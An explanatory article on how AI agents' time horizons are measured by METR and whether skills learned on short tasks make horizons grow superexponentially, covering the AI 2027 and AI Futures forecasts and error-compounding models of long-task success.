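# Do skills learned on short tasks make AI agents' time horizons grow faster?

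## Task length, time horizons and the skills in question

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files, read the results and choose its next action. Researchers increasingly compare agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. They measure task length by how long a skilled person needs to do the same task. In 2019 the best horizon was about two seconds. By late 2026 it had reached hours on some measures and days on others, and forecasters disagree about whether growth will keep its pace or speed up.

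One argument for a speed-up is that agents trained on short tasks learn to plan, check their work, recover from errors and use tools, and that these skills still work on much longer tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon would then require less new capability than the last, and so take less time. Forecasters call this pattern superexponential growth.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

The usual figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes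 nine minutes, converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run much faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours. The longest tasks take 30 hours.

Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human times. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt was automatically scored as a success or a failure.

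The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success as a function of the logarithm of task length. Written out, with t for the human time:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit gives two numbers for each agent, h and β. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which the formula gives a success probability of one half. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon equals h divided by 4^(1/β).

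Suppose the fit for some agent gives h = 2 hours and β = 1. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human working time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. Another agent with the same h but β = 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of seven and a half minutes, though it would do better than the first on eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was wider in METR's initial estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly eleven, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five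 hours*.

METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, addresses several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also requires the parts of a long task to depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system counts as long because each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in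 light of earlier attempts.

A task's measured length also depends on which humans are timed. METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

Multiplying human time by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI, which is a more awkward problem for any argument about doublings. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although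 both are tenfold increases. The time horizon of a steadily improving agent would grow faster between 2 and 30 minutes, whether or not any skill had carried over from shorter tasks.

### Where horizons stand

Through most of 2026, METR used a task suite called Time Horizon 1.1. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on it, the new values generally fell within the uncertainty of the old ones. In May, METR added a warning to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. METR needs both tasks that an agent completes and tasks that it fails to estimate its horizon, and the suite had few tasks left that the best agents failed. For example, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

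In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks with far longer estimated human times, so the 16-hour warning does not automatically apply to it. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is second-hand and best treated as approximate. METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement, and the results were much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

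Figures from inside AI companies are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate in October was 46% on research tasks that take humans two to four hours and 35% on tasks that take four to eight. That would put the 50% horizon on such work at a few hours at most. Naam, who criticises forecasts based on METR's chart, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap with METR's figures may come from how human task times are measured, since experts work faster than newcomers. Part may come from the tasks, since METR's have clear instructions and most real work does not. A time horizon therefore depends on the kind of work as well as the agent.

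### Working time, required steps, context and memory

Human working time is only one way for a task to be long. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, distinguishes three other properties that researchers often treat as the same. A task may need many actions in sequence. A model may have a long context, meaning it can attend to a large amount of text at once. A system may have long-term memory, so that what it learned in one step or session remains available in later ones.

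These can vary independently. The software around the model, which Chen and colleagues call the harness, can summarise earlier work so that a task of many actions fits in a short context, though the summary may lose an important detail. A shopping assistant that remembers a customer's shoe size from last month has long-term memory, but it may complete each job in a single reply.

The required steps of a task are the fewest actions that can complete it, and an agent that explores or makes mistakes takes more. The effective horizon is the number of separate decisions the agent has to make, which can be smaller than the number of required steps if one decision sets off many actions.

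The measures can differ widely, as the Tower of Hanoi shows. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With ten discs it requires exactly 1,023 moves, which a person who knows the rule can finish in about 17 minutes at one move a second. By contrast, a skilled newcomer might spend three hours finding a mistyped constant that makes a simulation program give wrong results, but the required steps are only to open the file, change the number and save. The repair takes about ten times as long as the puzzle in human time, even though the puzzle requires several hundred times as many steps. An agent that can write a short program to generate the moves reduces the puzzle's effective horizon to perhaps one decision.

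This matters because laboratory experiments on length mostly count steps, while METR counts hours. Going from five discs to ten in the Tower of Hanoi raises the required steps from 31 to 1,023, but the rule stays the same. A thirty-hour software project usually involves kinds of work that a one-hour project doesn't. Solving the longer puzzle therefore shows that an agent can keep applying what it knows, but not whether it could handle the larger project.

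### Planning, self-checking, error recovery and tool fluency

The four skills are easiest to tell apart on a single job. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges sales tax twice, and an agent receives a complaint about it, the shop's source code and a set of automated tests.

An agent that plans decides what steps to take before it edits anything, while an agent without this skill edits the first file that mentions tax. The planning agent reproduces the double charge, traces where the program calculates tax, changes the faulty part and then runs the tests. If it learns that the fault appears only on orders with a discount, for example, it revises the plan.

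Self-checking means comparing the work with what the task required. After changing the program, the agent independently calculates the correct total for a discounted order and compares it with the program's output. It also does this for cases the complaint did not mention. An agent without this skill reports that the bug is fixed after seeing only that the program runs.

An agent needs error recovery when, for example, its change stops the double charge but also removes all tax from foreign orders. A capable agent reads the failed test, undoes or narrows the change, and looks for another cause, while a weak one repeats the same edit with small variations. Recovery depends on checking, because an agent can't repair a fault it hasn't noticed, and checking is of little use if the agent has no other approach to try.

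Tool fluency is the ability to choose the right tool and use it correctly. For example, an agent fixing a fault in a program's tax calculation can use one search command to list every place where the program calculates tax, and check the project's version history to find which recent change introduced the fault. An agent without that fluency opens forty files one by one, or mistypes the command and misreads the error message.

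These skills correspond to failures that evaluators have observed. Kwa and colleagues classified failed runs by two OpenAI models, and their categories included poor planning or tool choice, giving up too early and repeating actions that had already failed. None of the four descriptions refers to task length, which makes the argument that skills carry over attractive. A programmer who tests each change on a ten-minute repair will probably do so on a ten-day one. It is harder to say whether that habit is enough for an agent on the ten-day repair, because the agent may also need to remember why it rejected an approach a week earlier.

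### How agents learn, and two forms of the claim

After a model has learned to predict large amounts of text, developers teach it such skills mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model worked examples, such as a record of how a good programmer fixed a bug, and adjust its internal parameters to make it more likely to produce the same steps. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives a score for each, called a reward, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. No one has to write out the correct steps, but there must be some way to score the result. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, links this to the large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

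Long tasks make reinforcement learning harder. If a repair takes 200 actions and the tests fail at the end, the agent gets a single score of zero for all 200, even if only one was a mistake. Working out which actions contributed to the result is called credit assignment. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that signals based only on the outcome become less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers respond by building ways to score individual steps. Long tasks also yield fewer scores for the same running time. If an agent's running time rises in proportion to human time, one 40-hour task takes as long to run as eighty half-hour tasks but gives only one result. Developers would therefore save a lot of running time if training on short tasks could replace training on long ones.

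Length transfer is any benefit on longer tasks that comes from having learned on shorter ones. The claim that it happens has a strong form and a weak form. Suppose an agent has trained only on repairs that take up to an hour and now faces repairs that take ten hours. In the strong form, called zero-shot length transfer, it completes a good share of the longer repairs without any training at that length. In the weak form, called a head start, it may fail nearly all of them at first but learns faster than an agent that never saw the short repairs, reaching a 50% success rate after, say, 1,000 practice attempts instead of 5,000.

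Zero-shot transfer and a head start require different experiments. To test zero-shot transfer, researchers stop training the agent and then give it longer tasks. To measure a head start, they train two agents at the new length, one with short-task experience and one without. They have to include the earlier training in the first agent's total, or the comparison will be biased towards the agent that had more practice. Evidence of a head start does not establish zero-shot transfer, since the agent in the example learned five times faster but still could not do the longer repairs until it had practised them.

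The strong form would provide most of the support that the argument for faster doublings requires, if the transfer reaches far enough, because horizons could then lengthen without training at each new length. Under the weak form, agents still need training at every length. A head start that always saves the same fraction of this training makes each doubling take less, but if the full amount rises from one doubling to the next, the reduced amount rises in the same proportion. For a head start to produce superexponential growth by itself, the fraction saved would have to increase as tasks get longer.

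METR's chart cannot show which form holds, if either does, because METR tests finished models and its data do not include the tasks developers trained them on. A model that completes ten-hour tasks may be using skills it learned on one-hour tasks, or it may have practised on ten-hour tasks.

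## How carried-over skills would shorten each doubling

METR's chart doesn't settle the question, so forecasters who expect superexponential growth have argued for it mainly from what long tasks require. The best-known argument comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, made it in a comment on METR's 2025 paper. He suggested that each doubling of the time horizon would take about 10% less time than the one before, because tasks require fewer and fewer additional skills as they get longer.

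### The premises

When an agent can do tasks up to some length but not longer ones, Kokotajlo thinks it lacks a skill that rarely matters below that length and usually matters above it. Of the skills that people have and AI lacks, he expects many to first become important at short task lengths, fewer at medium lengths, very few at long ones, and none beyond perhaps a few years.

His argument rests on four premises:

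1. Long tasks draw mostly on the same general skills as short tasks.
2. An agent that does well on short tasks already has most of those skills.
3. Each doubling of task length adds fewer new skills than the doubling before it.
4. AI systems acquire skills at a steady rate.

If all four hold, each doubling takes less time than the last. Kokotajlo argues that going from six minutes to an hour requires many more new skills than going from one day to ten days, though both are tenfold increases. A programmer who has only made six-minute fixes must learn to navigate unfamiliar code, reproduce a fault and test a change before taking on hour-long repairs. One who can manage a one-day repair already has these skills, and may need little more than better notes to manage a ten-day repair.

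The way people work gives the argument some support. They complete long projects by doing short tasks one after another, and deciding what to do next is itself a short task. An agent that could do both might be able to keep going for a very long time. However, an agent might be able to do every part of a project without knowing what the parts are. A programmer, for example, may be able to write any single function of a payment system without knowing which functions the system needs.

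Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, later gave a different version of the argument in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. He describes a project of months or years as a loop. The worker divides the project into subtasks and attempts one, then moves on to the next if the attempt succeeds, or tries again or revises the plan if it fails. Doing this well requires what Lifland calls long-horizon agency skills: making and revising plans, sensing which directions are promising, dividing up tasks, and noticing and correcting mistakes. He argues that these skills largely determine success on very long tasks, because the worker uses them repeatedly, while success on short tasks depends more on specialised knowledge.

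In this version, progress accelerates because a single improvement can apply to many tasks. An agent that became better at revising its plans would improve on nearly every long project at once, whereas it has to learn specialised knowledge piece by piece. Knowing how to recognise a shell script, for example, does not help it repair a molecular simulation. Progress on long tasks would therefore be more sudden than progress on short ones.

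Kokotajlo's comment and Lifland's reply differ on what an agent that does well on short tasks has learned. Kokotajlo's list of skills implies that it has most of what longer tasks need, while Lifland argues that it may have a great deal of knowledge but little ability to plan. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that when work on the scenario began, Kokotajlo's sense was that AI systems were already very good at things other than long-horizon agency and mainly needed training in that. Such training would have to use tasks long enough to require planning. The skills would then have to carry over from, for example, day-long tasks to month-long ones, and success on five-minute tasks would be weak evidence that they do.

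### The growth assumption in the AI 2027 forecast

In *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a system. They thought that doubling the horizon from one month to two might take less AI progress than doubling it from one hour to two, because long-horizon reasoning "easily generalizes from short to long time horizons".

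Lifland assigned a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth, and 10% to growth in which each doubling takes longer than the last. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. These probabilities exclude any speed-up from AI systems doing AI research, which the two modelled separately. That speed-up could shorten doublings even if no skills carried over from short tasks to long ones.

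In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The starting point was an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, and the median estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, the total approaches 45 months as n increases but never exceeds it. Any number of doublings fits into 45 months, so the horizon would become unlimited by the end of 2028. The table compares this with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. It uses working time, as the forecast does, so a year is 2,000 hours and a month is about 167.

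| 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a constant 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 1 work-month | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| 10 work-years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 work-years | 22.9 | 103 | 41 |

The assumption shortens the forecast by only about two weeks over the first two doublings, but by 14 months by the time the horizon reaches a work-month. Its effect therefore depends on how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. The two forecasters disagreed widely about that. Lifland's median was ten work-years and Jurkovic's was one and a half work-months. At those medians, shrinking doublings bring the required horizon about 36 months sooner for Lifland and about 16 months sooner for Jurkovic.

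The 10% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, agents would reach a time horizon of one work-month in about 34 months. If each were 20% shorter, they would reach it in about 20 months.

The formula also contains no task lengths. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes unlimited within 45 months whether the agent starts at 15 minutes or at 15 seconds. This can't be right if growth accelerates because long tasks require few new skills, since an agent that starts at 15 seconds still has most of the short-task skills to learn. Lifland addressed this in a May 2025 update to the forecast, which gives superexponential growth a lower probability at the start and a higher one as horizons lengthen. Growth is superexponential from the outset in only a quarter of the updated simulations. This change alone moved his median date for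 a superhuman coder five months later under this method. Together with other corrections, the largest concerning diminishing returns to research, it moved the date from August 2027 to February 2029.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland concludes that he should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45% from the start. The group's overall forecasts had become later, but for other reasons.

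### Constant and rising transfer

The argument depends most on the premise that each doubling requires fewer new skills than the one before. Like a head start, a saving that stays the same fraction of each doubling is not enough to make growth accelerate.

Suppose that tasks twice as long as an agent can now handle require 100 units of skill. The agent already has 90 of them and learns 2.5 units a month, so it is ready after four months. If it again lacks 10 units out of 100 at the next doubling, that doubling also takes four months. Learning all 100 units from nothing would take 40 months, so the carried-over skills make each doubling much shorter. But the horizon still grows exponentially, because each doubling takes the same time. Even if 99% of the skills carried over, every doubling would still take about 12 days.

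The table shows how long four successive doublings take under different assumptions, with the agent always learning 2.5 units a month.

| Assumption | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always has 90% of the skills; total demand stays at 100 units | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent has 90%, then 92%, 94% and 96%; total demand stays at 100 units | 4 months | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
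| Agent has 90%, then 92%, 94% and 96%; total demand grows by half each time | 4 months | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If the share of skills carried over rises and the total an agent needs stays constant, doublings get shorter, as Kokotajlo expects. But if longer tasks require more in total, the share can rise just as quickly while doublings get longer. For example, the agent could have 96% of what it needs by the fourth doubling, but the missing 4% would still be a larger amount than the 10% it lacked at the start if the total had grown enough. Doublings get shorter only if the amount the agent lacks shrinks. To make each doubling 10% shorter, that amount would have to fall from 10 units to 9, then 8.1, then about 7.3.

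Suppose researchers show that agents trained on one-hour tasks keep 90% of their success rate on two-hour tasks. That would be good evidence of length transfer, but it would fit both exponential and superexponential growth. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to repeat the test at several lengths and check whether the loss shrinks as tasks get longer.

Counting skills also assumes that an agent either has a skill or lacks it. In practice, an agent may check its work half as well as a person does and improve gradually. Kokotajlo accepts this but thinks it changes little. It could change a good deal, because even if a ten-day task requires no skills that a one-day task doesn't, the agent may still have to improve a lot. Small chances of error add up over many steps, so it would need to use the same skills with far fewer lapses.

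### The AI Futures model's difficulty parameter

In December 2025 the same group, AI Futures Project, replaced its forecast with the *AI Futures Model*. The model predicts, among other things, when an AI company will have an automated coder, an AI that can take over the work of the company's entire coding staff. Like the earlier forecast, it extends METR's trend, but it measures progress towards each doubling of the time horizon by effective compute instead of months. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers provide twice the effective compute.

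The model's parameter d sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. If d is 1, effective compute has to grow by the same factor for every doubling, for example tenfold each time. If d is below 1, the required factor shrinks with each doubling, and if d is above 1, it grows.

The published model sets d to 0.92 by default, so each doubling requires 8% less progress than the last, measured in factors of ten of effective compute. If the first doubling requires one unit of progress, the tenth requires about half a unit, and infinitely many doublings require 12.5 units in total. With d at 0.85, the tenth requires less than a quarter of a unit, and the total is less than seven units.

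Small changes in d move the model's dates by years. With the default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task) from July 2034 to some time after 2045. Another group of settings, with d at 0.85, reproduces the original scenario's 2027 dates. Raising d to 1 there delays superintelligence from December 2027 to November 2034. In AI Futures Project's account of the model, Kokotajlo reports that with his own settings, purely exponential growth delays the automated coder by about five years, to 2034.

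He also says that if the horizon keeps doubling every four months or so, close to the recent rate when he wrote, an automated coder would arrive in 2030 even with exponential growth. His date therefore depends about as much on the present doubling time as on whether later doublings will be shorter. He thinks the recent rate more likely reflects a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning since 2024 than superexponential growth, because scores on other benchmarks, which he does not expect to grow superexponentially, also began rising faster.

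Using effective compute also separates the difficulty of each doubling from the pace of progress, which the AI 2027 forecast's 10% rule combined. With d at 0.92, each doubling needs 8% less growth in effective compute than the one before. If that growth also slowed by 8% from each doubling to the next, the doubling time would stay constant, so doublings get shorter only if it slows by less. AI Futures Project considers a slowdown quite possible because chip production, investment, energy and the supply of researchers all have limits, though AI systems that help with research would speed growth up. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030, the model's result, to mid-2032, partly because suitable training data might be harder to obtain than the model assumes. A shortage of data would particularly affect the premise that AI systems learn at a steady rate, since records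 of month-long projects are rarer than records of short ones and take much longer to produce.

AI Futures Project also sets d below 1 because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, which exponential growth cannot reach in a finite time. This argument would apply even if nothing learned on short tasks helped with long ones.

### Whether the human pattern holds for AI

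Most of the support for the idea that each doubling of task length adds less difficulty than the last comes from observing people. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that, for humans, one-month and two-month tasks seem closer in difficulty than one-day and two-day tasks. They added that this might not hold for AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do.

An employer may give a programmer a one-week trial and then offer a job that lasts for years, because people who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. The employer does not have to test whether applicants can keep commitments, return to unfinished work and learn from colleagues, since nearly all of them have had years of practice. An AI system might pass the same trial because it knows a great deal about programming, and still lack these other abilities. Its success over one week would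 then predict its success over a year much less well than a person's would.

Whether an agent that can do one week of work can also do many may depend on the kind of week. To reliably do a week of ordinary office work, with vague instructions and requirements that change halfway through, an agent would have to plan, keep track of what it had done and recover from its mistakes. Such an agent could plausibly do many of these weeks in a row. But METR's tasks are tidier than office work, so an agent might have a measured horizon of several months before it could do one real week. The acceleration could still happen, but it would start at a longer measured horizon than the comparison with humans implies.

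The shortening might also not last. A reader of *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* asked how Lifland could know that tasks longer than 12 or 48 hours don't need something missing from his list of agency skills. If they do, the amount an agent has to learn would rise again at that length, and doublings would take longer even if they had been getting shorter until then.

### Faster horizons without faster progress

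Doublings could speed up even if AI capability keeps growing at a steady rate. This could happen if making tasks longer adds little difficulty, as Fithian found for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

Suppose capability grows from zero by one point a month and an automated coder needs 30 points. The automated coder arrives in month 30, whether its time horizon is one month or ten years. The objection is that a claim about how capability translates into task length gives no reason to expect capability to reach 30 points any sooner.

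Lifland accepts part of this in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, where he limits his claim to horizons measured by how long tasks take people and does not expect every measure of AI capability to accelerate in the same way. But nobody knows in advance that the automated coder needs 30 points. AI Futures Project estimates the requirement by choosing a horizon that would be long enough and working out how much progress the trend needs to reach it. The curve's shape therefore affects that estimate, and with it the forecast date, even though it doesn't affect how fast capability grows.

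This reply assumes that the required horizon stays the same when the curve changes. Kokotajlo was unsure that it should, because switching to exponential growth also changed how he interpreted the length of a horizon. A reader of AI Futures Project's post estimated that a software engineer does about ten years of actual software engineering in a career. The reader argued that an AI with an 80% horizon of ten years would therefore already be superhuman, and that a horizon of one month might be enough. Kokotajlo replied that exponential growth with a lower required horizon was a reasonable view, and that anyone could represent it in the model by setting d to 1.

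On the AI 2027 forecast's figures, constant doublings reach a horizon of one work-month after 42 months, while shrinking doublings reach ten work-years after 37. So two forecasters who disagree about whether doublings will speed up could still expect an automated coder within five months of each other, if the one who expects constant doublings thinks it needs a horizon of one work-month and the other thinks it needs ten work-years.

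## From errors per step to the length of task completed

An agent can have every skill a long task needs and still fail, because a longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake. A simple formula links an agent's rate of mistakes to the length of task it can complete. We can use it to work out when better error recovery would make time horizons double faster, and when it would only increase them once.

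### The formula and the recovery rate

Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that a single action is correct. Assume that p is the same at every step, that the steps don't affect one another, and that any error ruins the task. The agent then completes two steps with probability p × p, and a task of H steps with probability p^H. Setting p^H equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the agent's 50% length, the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time:

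H = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a p of 0.99 and a 50% length of about 69 steps. For it to succeed 80% of the time, the task can be no longer than about 22 steps.

Real agents repair some of their errors. If r is the recovery rate, only the fraction (1 − r) of errors does lasting damage, and the uncorrected error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). When that rate is small, the 50% length is close to

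H ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has a 50% length of about 693 steps. If it repairs 95%, the length is about 1,386 steps. The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take, in which the agent can make new errors.

### A single jump or faster growth

An agent that learns to repair 90% of its errors can complete tasks about ten times longer, whatever its initial error rate. One that errs on 10% of steps goes from about 7 steps to 69, and one that errs on 0.1% goes from 693 to 6,931. This supports part of the claim about carried-over skills, since a habit learned on short tasks would help at every length. But it is a one-time gain of a little over three doublings.

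This tenfold improvement could still look like acceleration for a while. If horizons were doubling every seven months and agents also gained the improvement over two years, the doubling time would fall to about three and a half months during those years, then return to seven. Someone who looked at the chart halfway through could not tell this from the start of superexponential growth.

Further doublings require the uncorrected error rate to halve again each time. For an agent that errs on 1% of steps, the recovery rates would have to be these:

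| Share of errors repaired | Uncorrected errors per 10,000 steps | 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 69 steps |
| 50% | 50 | 138 |
| 75% | 25 | 277 |
| 87.5% | 12.5 | 554 |
| 93.75% | 6.25 | 1,109 |

Growth accelerates only if each halving takes less time than the one before. That would happen if, for example, the recovery rate rose from 90% by one percentage point a month. The first halving would take five months and the second two and a half, and after ten months the agent would repair every error. However, the errors that remain once an agent can repair 90% are probably the hardest to notice. A failed command produces an error message, while a wrong assumption about what the customer wanted may produce none. If so, each halving would take more work than the last.

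There is little direct evidence on how much computing power it takes to halve an agent's error rate per step. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gave an estimate for model error in general in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power, and that the next halving takes another factor of a million. The errors that make agents fail must take much less computing power to reduce, because METR's time horizons have doubled more than a dozen times since 2019 without a millionfold increase in computing power for each doubling.

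### Why length seems to explode

The 50% length stays low over most of the range of step accuracy, then rises steeply near 100%. It is 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The curve looks so steep because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so ever larger gains in length come from ever smaller gains in accuracy. When length and error rate are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the same numbers form almost a straight line, and a tenth of the error rate gives about ten times the length.

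Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to argue that short-task benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. For the 50% length to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, per-step accuracy has to rise from 50% to about 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The first doubling requires a gain of about 21 percentage points, but the last requires only about 2. Scores on short tasks can therefore almost stop rising while length keeps doubling at a steady rate.

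This is a good reason to think that progress on long tasks can continue even as scores flatten. In this sequence, the length of task completed doubles at a constant pace, so it isn't evidence of superexponential growth. For the doublings to speed up, accuracy would have to approach 100% more quickly than it does here.

### A test of execution alone

Sinha and colleagues also measured how far language models get on tasks that require no planning or knowledge. They suspected that models that failed on lengthened puzzles could work out what to do but made mistakes in carrying it out. Other researchers had interpreted those failures as an inability to reason.

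Each model received a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The list contained all the knowledge the task required, and the model didn't have to plan because the word given in each turn determined which number to add.

The researchers first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

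Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones in the same family, even when both were nearly perfect on the first step. The benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew, though each family had at most four sizes, which is too few to establish a law. The extra knowledge usually credited to larger models could not have helped here.

The models were also nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Keeping a running total of numbers they were given directly was harder, and their accuracy slowly declined. Having to look up the numbers and keep the total was harder still. An agent's accuracy on separate short tasks can therefore overstate its step accuracy when the same operations are part of a longer task.

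Reasoning before answering made a very large difference. In another test, the researchers gave the models many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could not handle more than six. These are the results for four models that reason at length before they answer:

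| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

The last column shows the per-step accuracy implied by the p^H formula and the researchers' step counts. GPT-5's implied accuracy is only about 0.04 percentage points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's, but GPT-5 completes five times as many steps.

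These models date from 2025, and later tests use different tasks. Without written reasoning, the limit has hardly moved. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can reliably follow a chain of only five or six links. Newer models do far more with reasoning, but small differences in accuracy still compound. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) follows six models through command-line tasks divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, 47% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs and 16% of GLM-5.3-Flash's passed every segment. The averages are geometric means, so they must multiply out to these totals, and the result illustrates the p^H formula without testing it.

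The benchmark *LongCoT* consists of 2,500 problems in subjects such as chemistry, mathematics and chess. The leading models can do each step on its own, but a full solution may take hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. GPT 5.2 had the best score when the benchmark was released, at 9.8%. The model has to work out the steps itself, so poor planning may explain part of the low score.

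### Errors that lead to more errors

In the running-total test, the models' accuracy on each new step fell as the turns went by. Sinha and colleagues considered whether the conversation had become too long or the models' own mistakes were misleading them. To separate these explanations, they changed the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

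Both explanations turned out to be right. Even with a fully correct record, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1. All the models did worse as the researchers added errors to the record, including those with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a correct record. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to the way models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

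Self-conditioning affects the 50% length only if the agent can recover from errors. If any error is fatal, the task has already failed by the time the first mistake enters the record. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has a 50% length of 693 steps. If its error rate tripled once the record contained a mistake, even a repaired one, its 50% length from then on would be only about 231 steps.

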